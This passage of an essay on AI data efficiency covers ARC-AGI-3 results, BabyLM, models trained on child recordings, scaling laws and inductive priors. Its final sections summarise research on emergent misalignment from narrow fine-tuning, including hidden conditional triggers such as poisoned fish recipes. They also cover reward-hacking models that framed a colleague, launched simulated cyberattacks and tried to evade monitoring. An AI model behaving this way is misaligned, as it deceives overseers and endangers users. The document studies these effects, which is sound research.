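High scores are more sensitive to the baseline. Suppose the second-best person needed 20 actions on a level and the median person needed 25. A model that took 25 would have scored 64% before April and would score 100% now. Matching the baseline now requires playing as well as a typical person who succeeded, rather than nearly as well as the best of about ten people.

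### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to find out why the two models, both from spring 2026, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the familiar game's rules. Their pretraining had given them a prior that was strong but wrong for these games. Clearing a level could also mislead them. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did, kept the same false idea on the second level and never recovered.

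The table shows how scores rose from then on. The scores come from ARC Prize's list of results and, for the newest models in the standard set-up, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two columns differ in how much of its earlier thinking a model could keep between moves.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
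| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With that margin, it would probably have scored well against the second-best person too.

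Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It reduced each game to a kind of algebra, with short codes for where things were, what each control did and which moves to make in which order. One plan was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs, which it didn't allow for the main scores, Astra built a maze solver for one game and then added a model of the moving guards. EMPA also learned a game's rules and planned with them, but its designers had given it a language for the rules, while Astra made up its own.

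Not every recent model does well on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from November, solved 96.5% of the original ARC puzzles but scored 2.6% on the games. Evidently, a model that can find a rule from a few given examples can't necessarily choose informative moves and remember what it learned from them.

### What a model remembers between moves

In the standard set-up, the testing software discards a model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model can still see its past moves and the brief notes it wrote with them. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the software also deletes the oldest part. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and summarises a long record instead of deleting its oldest part.

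Astra had the same weights and played the same games in both set-ups, so its prior was the same. Keeping its reasoning still raised its best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. When ARC Prize set Astra to reason only a little before each move, it scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% with the adapter. A model can therefore look like a slow learner just because it keeps losing what it has worked out. On the games that Astra solved in both set-ups, the adapter also cut total token use by 49%, presumably because the model no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

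Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. But the adapter only lets a model keep what it found out for itself. People also remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so testing with the adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. That distinction seems right, because a harness built for the benchmark supplies part of the solution. With one that researchers at Duke University designed using a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

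ARC Prize still reports both scores. The standard set-up gives every company's model the same interface and tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down.

### What it means to match people

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. But leading models that understood a game generally completed it about as efficiently as people. The agent that Dubey and colleagues tested, which started with no prior knowledge, needed about 4 million actions for one small game. A pretrained model can now learn a new game from no more experience than a person needs, without the hundreds of experts that Patel describes.

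The human baseline makes people look better than they were. The commenter momom2 objects that it counts only people who completed a level, and that a game qualifies if just two people in ten finish it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a model that scores nearly 100% is far ahead of the average person.

On the other hand, the testers received a $5 bonus for each game they finished and nothing for using few moves. Pressing a key to see what happens is often easier than thinking, so they probably made moves they didn't need. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and their successful attempts took about 950 actions on average. Nobody seems to have tested how few moves people would need if each one cost them money. Astra's lead of about 50% might shrink or disappear under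 that condition, though it is hard to imagine people leading by a factor of a thousand.

The action count also leaves out the testers' decades of life and all of Astra's training, so it doesn't measure how much data either needed to become a quick learner. The result does rule out one explanation of the overall data gap, that models trained by current methods can't learn anything new as efficiently as people.

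### Pictures for people, numbers for models

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a picture, while models receive text that gives the colour of each of its 4,096 squares. Critics argue that this difference favours people, who have had a good prior for shapes and movement since infancy. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this from the original ARC puzzles. The researchers laid the puzzles out like ordinary images and trained an image network on ARC data alone. The network solved 60.4% of them, close to the average person's score and far more than other models trained from scratch.

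*DiG-bench* (2026) tested the idea on the newer games by rewriting five of the public ones as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that scored under 1% in March, cleared every level, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. But the text versions lost some of the spatial logic, so they may have been easier. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also argues that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game with the Duke harness while reading the same kind of text.

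The visual format may well explain part of the early gap between people and AI models. But OpenAI's changes to the set-up affected only what Astra remembered, so if the format favours people, Astra still had that disadvantage when it beat them. The format is therefore not a reason to dismiss the later scores.

### Practice on similar games

A model might also do well because its developers trained it on games much like these. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something similar happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, whether or not the developers intended it. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, and repeat this millions of times. The model then needs to learn very little during the test.

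The Foundation tried to prevent this by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them harder than the public ones, with different rules. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and acknowledges a small risk that these leak through the companies' systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the two settings the company changed don't specifically target the benchmark, but this claim doesn't cover the training data. Outsiders can't check how many similar games Astra had practised on.

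Such practice would mean that Astra's prior fits a narrower range of tasks than the score suggests, though the count of actions would still be correct. The meta-trained networks were similarly limited, learning quickly only within one family of problems. To find out whether Astra's prior is broad or narrow, researchers would need games that differ from ARC-AGI-3 as much as ARC-AGI-3 was meant to differ from everything before it.

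### Cost and the simplicity of the games

Astra's best run cost $18,817. If that covered one attempt at each of the 55 games, Astra cost about $340 a game, or 27 times the $12.78 that a tester received per game before bonuses. ARC Prize also values the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity at 0.067 cents a game, which would make Astra about 500,000 times as expensive. But this second comparison sets a commercial price against the cost of energy alone, so the gap in energy use must be smaller. Astra used a great deal of computation in place of some of the moves a person would make.

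Good results no longer require that much money. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition by running an open-weight model on one graphics card for nine hours. The system tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. But its designers built it for this benchmark, so some of its efficiency comes from them.

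The games are also simpler than most of what people learn. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, so one trial can be enough to establish a rule, whereas noisy data would require repeated observations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the result is impressive, but he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. In such tasks, a learner has to decide what is worth achieving and may wait months to find out whether it chose well.

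## Models trained on as much data as a child

The models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A data-matched experiment gives a model about as much data as a child gets and compares what the two have learned. Any difference must then come from the learners, the kind of data, or how often each learner goes over it.

### The BabyLM challenge

The best-known experiment of this kind is BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Participants train a language model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in the harder track (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). At the average rate recorded in two-year-olds' homes, a child would hear 10 million words in about 19 months and 100 million in about 16 years.

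Many of the tests are about grammar. In BLiMP, a model receives pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. The 2026 tests, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), also check whether a model can keep track of objects in a story. Others measure how human-like a model is by comparing its difficulty with each word to people's reading times and to the age at which children learn the word.

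The 2023 round of the BabyLM Challenge drew more than 30 entries, and the best scored higher than leading large language models on tests of grammar and language understanding. New training techniques and more passes through the text helped most. Curriculum learning, which puts easy material before hard, seems closer to how children learn but helped less. *Bigger is not always better*, a 2025 paper by the organisers Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, but not yet by methods that a child could plausibly use.

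The best entry in the 2024 BabyLM Challenge was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden from the middle of a sentence. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training and that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models.

The BabyLM challenge's rules now allow at most ten passes through the text but don't limit computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained to fill in hidden words, with the method for selecting those words changing during training. Hiding different words each time turns the same sentence into a new exercise, which may explain why training on hidden words works well when text is scarce. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*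 (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 challenge.

Large language models train on trillions of words, but the BabyLM entries learn much of English grammar from far fewer, so most of that text must go towards other abilities, such as knowing facts and writing code. But the entries don't match children. Their text is already divided into words, they can go through all of it ten times, and they are tested on choosing the better of two sentences, which is much easier than saying something sensible.

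### The news report of August 2026

The Futurism article *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) draws on interviews that MIT Technology Review had published the day before, not on a new experiment. One interview was with Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford. Frank said that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but "if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator".

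Frank's claim is compatible with the BabyLM results. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and BabyLM's entrants have since found ways to get more from the same amount of text. But Frank is talking about producing language, and a model could write nonsense and still do well on most of the BabyLM tests, which measure how well it judges or classifies sentences.

Children may have an advantage because they choose what to learn from. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Professor Rowland argues that children seek out experiences by crawling towards new toys or pointing at things, and adapt their learning to what happens. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the independent writer Gwern (2024) doubts that this explains much, because children's choices don't look very informative. They may watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, Gwern spent weeks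 making Mario jump into the first pit to hear the sound effect. But repetition is still useful if the child didn't learn everything the first time.

### Learning from recordings of one child

A few researchers have trained models on what individual children saw or heard. The best-known example, from 2024, used 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, about 1% of the child's waking hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. The model had no built-in knowledge of language and learned to give similar representations to words and images that occurred together. When matching a word to one of four pictures, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

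The model's mistakes came from its narrow experience. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024) reports that it confused hands with sand because most of the images that went with "hand" were from the beach. The model shows that simple association is enough to learn some nouns from a small part of one childhood, but not that children learn them this way.

Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, used much more complete recordings. They placed cameras and microphones in 15 homes for most of each child's first 1,000 days and have analysed eight of the children so far, who were near 6 to 27 million words of speech each. They trained a separate model for each child, starting from random weights:

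1. One network divides the speech into slices of 20 milliseconds and sorts them into 512 kinds of sound.
2. A second network learns to predict the next sound from the ones before it.
3. The model hears the recordings in their original order, one day at a time. After each day it also replays earlier speech, mostly from recent days.
4. A word counts as learned once the model has confidently predicted at least 90% of its length on 15 occasions.

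The models learned to distinguish almost all the sounds of English by about 15 months of simulated age. They also learned words on nearly the same schedule as the children. Raviv and colleagues compared the ages at which each child and its model reached 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of a standard word list, and found an average difference of 22 days.

That match is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers adjusted three settings separately for each child, including the amount of replay and the size of the learning steps, so the timing agrees partly by design. They also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech made from transcripts. Most importantly, the models learned only what words sound like, while the parents reported which words their children understood.

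The experiments with less data or less replay are more informative about efficiency. With all the recordings from a child the researchers call Coral, the model learned nearly all of the 649 listed words by 24 months. With 30% of each day's speech it learned only 80, and with 10% it learned none. Coral heard about 10 million words a year, so 30% is about 8,200 words a day. Many children hear that little at home and still learn to talk. The settings were chosen for the full recordings, though, so a model tuned for less speech might do better.

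Replay mattered just as much, because the model needed about 25 to 30 exposures to each day's speech. Coral's recordings contain up to eight hours of speech a day, so the model went through as much as 200 to 240 hours of speech for every day of Coral's life. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the brain replaying memories during sleep. Children must therefore either replay speech much faster than they heard it or learn more than the model does from a single exposure.

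### Children and networks learning the same categories

Qiu and Leong matched the data much more closely by having children and a network learn from the same six pairs of pictures. They used both easy pairs and harder ones, in which other features, such as colour, varied along with the one that mattered. The table shows the scores on the harder pairs when one, three and six of them were labelled.

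| Feature that defined the category | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 79%, 94%, 90% | 60%, 53%, 60% |
| Pattern | 81%, 73%, 82% | 72%, 98%, 93% |
| Size | 56%, 62%, 48% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The children still did well on shape, but on size they did about as well as guessing, even when all six pairs had labels. More labels didn't help them notice size, which they were inclined to ignore. The network had the opposite problem with shape.

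A network's training goal can also create a bias. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two experiments on turning statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can swim has eaten" into a question, English speakers move "has", which belongs to the main clause, rather than "can", which comes first. In 2018, researchers found that networks learned an incorrect rule based on word order. In 2025, another group trained networks on the same data with a different, more realistic goal, and these learned the correct rule, which is based on sentence structure.

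### Whether a larger model would need less data

The brain has many more connections than any language model has parameters, and larger models generally need less data. Researchers can estimate how much less from a formula fitted to many training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited data.

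The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger therefore means using 1% less data. This reduces the second term by about a percent of its value and increases the third by about b percent. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The second term is therefore b/a times the third, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no second term, so it can reach the same total error with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Rearranging gives

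D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues, who published the formula in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, estimated a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With those values, making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 8.5. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit to about a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which gives a factor of 7.1. Patel's figure of about ten is close to both.

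The LessWrong essay estimates that the brain has about 15 times as many synapses as Anthropic's Claude Mythos is rumoured to have parameters. If we treat a synapse as a parameter and use the corrected fit, a model 15 times larger than the compute-optimal size would need about a quarter of the data.

These figures apply to models that split their training computation optimally between model size and data. Many developers instead train a smaller model on more data, because smaller models cost less to run. Such models would gain more from being larger. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and by the corrected formula an infinitely large model could match it with about 33 times less data. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. Even a 33-fold reduction would shrink a 100,000-fold gap only to about 3,000-fold.

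The formula describes one kind of network, trained in one way, that sees each piece of text about once. It doesn't cover training on repeated data or with stronger regularisation (anything that discourages a network from memorising its examples). Large networks that see the same text many times especially need regularisation. The formula shows that size alone can't close the gap under ordinary training, but a different training method could have a different curve.

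Gwern proposes training an extremely large network on a small, varied set of data, with strong regularisation and very large learning steps. Gwern expects the network to perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, then settle into a solution that generalises as people do. Training models with trillions of parameters this way, for relatively few steps, would test the idea. The idea would explain why the brain has so many connections and so little data, but Gwern rates it "unlikely".

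Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has more evidence behind it. According to the LessWrong essay, the method finds pairs of related documents in a collection and trains a model to write one from the other. That model then writes new documents to add to the collection. With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text. It adds no facts from outside the collection, but it captures connections between documents that ordinary training misses.

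### Giving a model a prior before it sees language

Another way to reduce the text a model needs is to train it on something else first. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work the LessWrong essay describes, used cellular automata, which are grids where a simple rule updates each cell based on its neighbours. Each training sequence followed a different random rule, so the model had to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. This gave it practice at inferring new patterns, as in meta-learning.

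After training on about 160 million tokens of grid data, the model learned from web text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started with random weights. It also did better than a model that had first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. This suggests the model had learned how to look for patterns, since the grids contained nothing about language.

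In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models on piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata, protein sequences or random numbers before training them on BabyLM's English, Dutch and Chinese text. Counting the tokens from both stages, the best of these models needed about 60% as many as a model trained only on the language text to reach the same prediction error.

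However, the better predictions brought almost no improvement on BabyLM's tests, where scores differed by about one percentage point. Training first on English Wikipedia reduced the error much more than any other material did, which differs from Lee and colleagues' result. The two studies used different automata, models and text, so it's hard to tell why. Even random numbers helped a little, so a small part of the gain may come from having trained the network beforehand, whether or not the material had useful structure. For now, these methods give a model a modest head start in predicting text, and there is little evidence that they help it understand more from the same words.

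Neural networks use simple curves to transform the numbers that pass through them, and designers normally choose these curves from a few standard shapes. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let training choose the shapes instead. They then kept only these curves, which took just 128 numbers to describe, and trained a new network with them.

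Tuning the curves to a dataset improved learning on all seven datasets tested. Curves tuned to ordinary English also worked well for code and were no worse than standard ones for mathematics, but curves tuned to mathematics made it harder to learn English or code. Curves tuned on text with its tokens shuffled worked very poorly, so the useful ones must have captured something about token order. The study used small models, with 40 to 120 million parameters, and mostly measured prediction error. But it supports the argument about the genome, because a bias that speeds up learning can take up very little space.

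### Whether computation buys the savings

The LessWrong essay argues that most ways of saving data use more computation. It describes some methods that save both, such as cellular automata, but predicts that these easy gains will run out.

The experiments above partly support this. Raviv and colleagues' models needed 25 to 30 exposures to each day's speech, synthetic bootstrapping requires an extra model to write the new documents, and the 2024 BabyLM entries that used more computation generally scored higher. Veitsman and colleagues' results are evidence against it. Their 60% includes the first stage of training, so a model of the same size also needed about 40% less computation to reach the same error. So far, the savings that require no extra computation are less than twofold. Even a twofold saving, though valuable to a company with a large training budget, would barely narrow a 100,000-fold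 gap.

Byrnes considers repeated passes through the same text, like imagined games, irrelevant when comparing AI with people, because people go over memories instead of taking in new data. Sleep is a possible exception, because a sleeping child takes in little new data anyway. Finding out whether replay during sleep could substitute for 200 hours of extra listening would require studying the brain rather than the models.

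It also matters whether each learner has to repeat the computation that finds good biases. Teney and colleagues had to train several networks together to find their 128 numbers, but anyone can now copy those numbers into a new network without repeating that training. Evolution's search for good biases also took an enormous amount of computation, and each child inherits the result.

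## Whether stronger priors make a system more predictable

A stronger prior makes a learner easier to predict only if the observer knows what that prior favours. Otherwise, the learner may confidently generalise in ways the observer doesn't expect. A prior is strong if it takes a lot of evidence to overturn, known if an observer can say in advance which generalisations it favours, and correct if those generalisations hold in the situations the learner will face. A prior can have any of these properties without the others.

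### What a known prior lets an observer forecast

When the training data leave several generalisations open, the prior determines which one the learner adopts. If a learner has seen "1,2 -> 3" (an example from Griffiths and colleagues), someone who knows that it thinks in terms of the number line can predict that it will also accept "10,11 -> 12". A stronger prior makes the prediction safer, because a few odd examples are less likely to change how the learner generalises.

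People predict each other partly by asking what they themselves would conclude. An adult who holds up an unfamiliar object and calls it a "zup" can expect a two-year-old to use the word for other things of the same shape, because the adult would too. The adult doesn't need to measure the child's prior to predict this. The method is much less useful for predicting a learner with a different prior, such as Qiu and Leong's network, which easily learned the size categories that children tended to miss.

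An incorrect prior can still make behavior predictable. When Dubey and colleagues put a princess in a video game, people went straight to her and missed the hidden rewards. The researchers could plan for this mistake because they knew what the players would expect.

Whether a prior is correct also depends on the subject. Teney and colleagues found that one standard activation curve worked better for language and code, while another worked better for mathematics. Most curves tuned to one type of mathematics question didn't carry over well to other types.

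### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose, as in the example of in-context learning, that each observation is twice as probable under the true hypothesis as under the only alternative. Each observation then doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1.

| Starting odds | Observations to reach 50% | Observations to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 5 |
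| 1,000 to 1 against the truth | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 against the truth | 20 | 25 |

Making the wrong prior a thousand times stronger adds only ten observations to the number needed to overcome it, and the Occam bound follows the same pattern. This is a small delay if observations are plentiful, but the learner is confidently wrong in the meantime. After 15 observations, the learner that started at a million to one still gives the false hypothesis a probability of about 97%.

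The calculation also assumes that the hypotheses disagree about the data. If both predict the training data equally well, each observation multiplies the odds by one, so even trillions of examples leave the odds unchanged. More data of the same kind can't correct a wrong prior or reveal that it is wrong. The error appears only when the hypotheses make different predictions, which may not happen until people are using the system.

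### Models that pass the same tests

Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. The best-known evidence is a 2020 study in which Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained sets of models that differed only in details such as their random starting weights. The models in each set did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their results differed on tests designed to resemble real use. The ordinary test data came from the same source as the training data, so researchers couldn't use it to tell which models would fail elsewhere.

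If random starting weights decide how models behave in use, their shared prior must constrain that behavior only weakly. A stronger shared prior would make the models behave more alike, which supports the argument that strong priors help prediction, though the models might then all make the same mistake.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that all learners have priors but differ in whether those priors are declared. Anyone can read and dispute the possible rules that EMPA starts with. A network's prior can't be checked against a single list because it is spread over many design choices. When the data fit more than one answer, the paper says, which one the network learns depends on its structure, its starting weights, the learning rule and when training stops.

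### Small training sets with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a case of a previously unknown prior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. This is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the requests said that the insecure code was for a security course.

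Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching good advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

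Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open-weight models. They trained the models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of answers to the eight questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice.

Other narrow training sets have changed models in stranger ways. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century.

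The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They scored each model from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible change. The scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Both extremes may be partly artefacts, because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual network untouched, and Ministral also became less capable, which can look like misalignment. But even the other six models ranged from 0.079 to 0.306, so knowing how one model reacts to a dataset is little help in predicting how another will.

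### A prior over characters

One explanation is that pretraining gives a model a prior over the characters it can play. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens a pretrained model to an author who has learned to write many kinds of people. Later training selects and refines one character, the assistant, and each training example is evidence about who that character is. The reasoning is the same as in Xie and colleagues' account of prompts, with characters in place of concepts.

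Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes insecure code for a class. This difference would explain why the stated purpose of the code mattered so much. Similarly, a person who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the 19th century.

The explanation also fits the earlier point about hypotheses that predict the same data. "Malicious in general" and "helpful except when writing code" both predict the insecure code in the 6,000 examples, so which one the model learns depends on its prior. Books and websites presumably contain more people who are malicious in general than people who are malicious only when writing code, which would make the prior favor the general hypothesis. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models learn the general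 solution much more easily than the narrow one.

Several experiments support this account. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that also appears when the model reads quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and can't contain a description of a villain, so the model probably already had much of what it needed to act like one.

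Nadaf tested this more directly on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that distinguish reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the original directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the result doesn't show that they affect only the broader misalignment.

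Other results fit this explanation less well. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful patterns and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. In Nadaf's own runs, fine-tuning on insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and fine-tuning on the same code requested for a class led to 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of what the explanation predicts.

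The explanation also suggests only the direction of a change. Its size can't be predicted until someone can estimate the prior over characters. Suppose the prior odds against a malicious character were a million to one, and each insecure answer were twice as probable from such a character. After the 6,000 examples, the model would be practically certain that the character was malicious. Yet most of GPT-4o's answers stayed harmless, perhaps because much of the probability went to careless or sarcastic characters, or perhaps because models don't update as Bayesian learners do.

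### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation to similar prompts. They measured how close 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully were to the fine-tuning prompts in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average. In models that were only told to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance.

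The correlation would probably be weaker for single questions, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. Their finding also doesn't rule out that models play characters, because a model could play different ones in different contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

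In another experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 2.1% of the time. But with only 20% insecure code, the rate was 31.2% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python. This resembles underspecification, since a model can look fine on standard tests and behave very differently in use.

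Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. But after Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned models on 10,000 helpful conversations, prompts with code-related cues still produced misaligned answers.

A different explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted answers caused more. Forgetting explains the effect of the good answers better than a malicious character does. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice also made a version of GPT-4o without safety training broadly misaligned.

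Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the effect is robust. In their first experiments, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the realigned model misaligned again. They used only one base model and did reproduce the original effect, so their results are more a warning about fragile experiments than evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

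Training that rewards cheating can have a narrower effect. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's attempt to reproduce this with open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but they did not consistently become broadly misaligned. Among the worst runs in one set-up, only 1.2–2.1% of answers to Betley's questions were misaligned, though the models framed a colleague in 4–27% of trials of another test.

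Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, from August 2026, describes a large model trained on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations it launched unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. This looks more like a learned strategy of pursuing reward than a generally malicious character. An observer who assumed the model was malicious would have wrongly predicted bad behaviour in the tests without a clear grader.

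Domingues and colleagues conclude that the cause remains open, partly because each explanation is based on different models, data and training methods. But the character and similarity explanations both depend on how the model was organised before fine-tuning, so under either one, the model's prior affected the outcome before anyone had identified that prior.

### Measuring a network's priors in advance

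For very small problems, researchers can measure a network's prior directly, as Mingard and colleagues did with random weights. They can't do this for a language model, because nobody can list all its behaviours. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of a network's preference for simple rules also depended on carefully controlled datasets.

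Some methods measure how strong a bias is without showing what it favours. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes one that estimates how likely a randomly chosen hypothesis is to do well on a task. If one in a million does, the task requires about 20 bits of inductive bias. But that number doesn't show what produces the bias in a particular network, so the paper proposes testing specific explanations instead.

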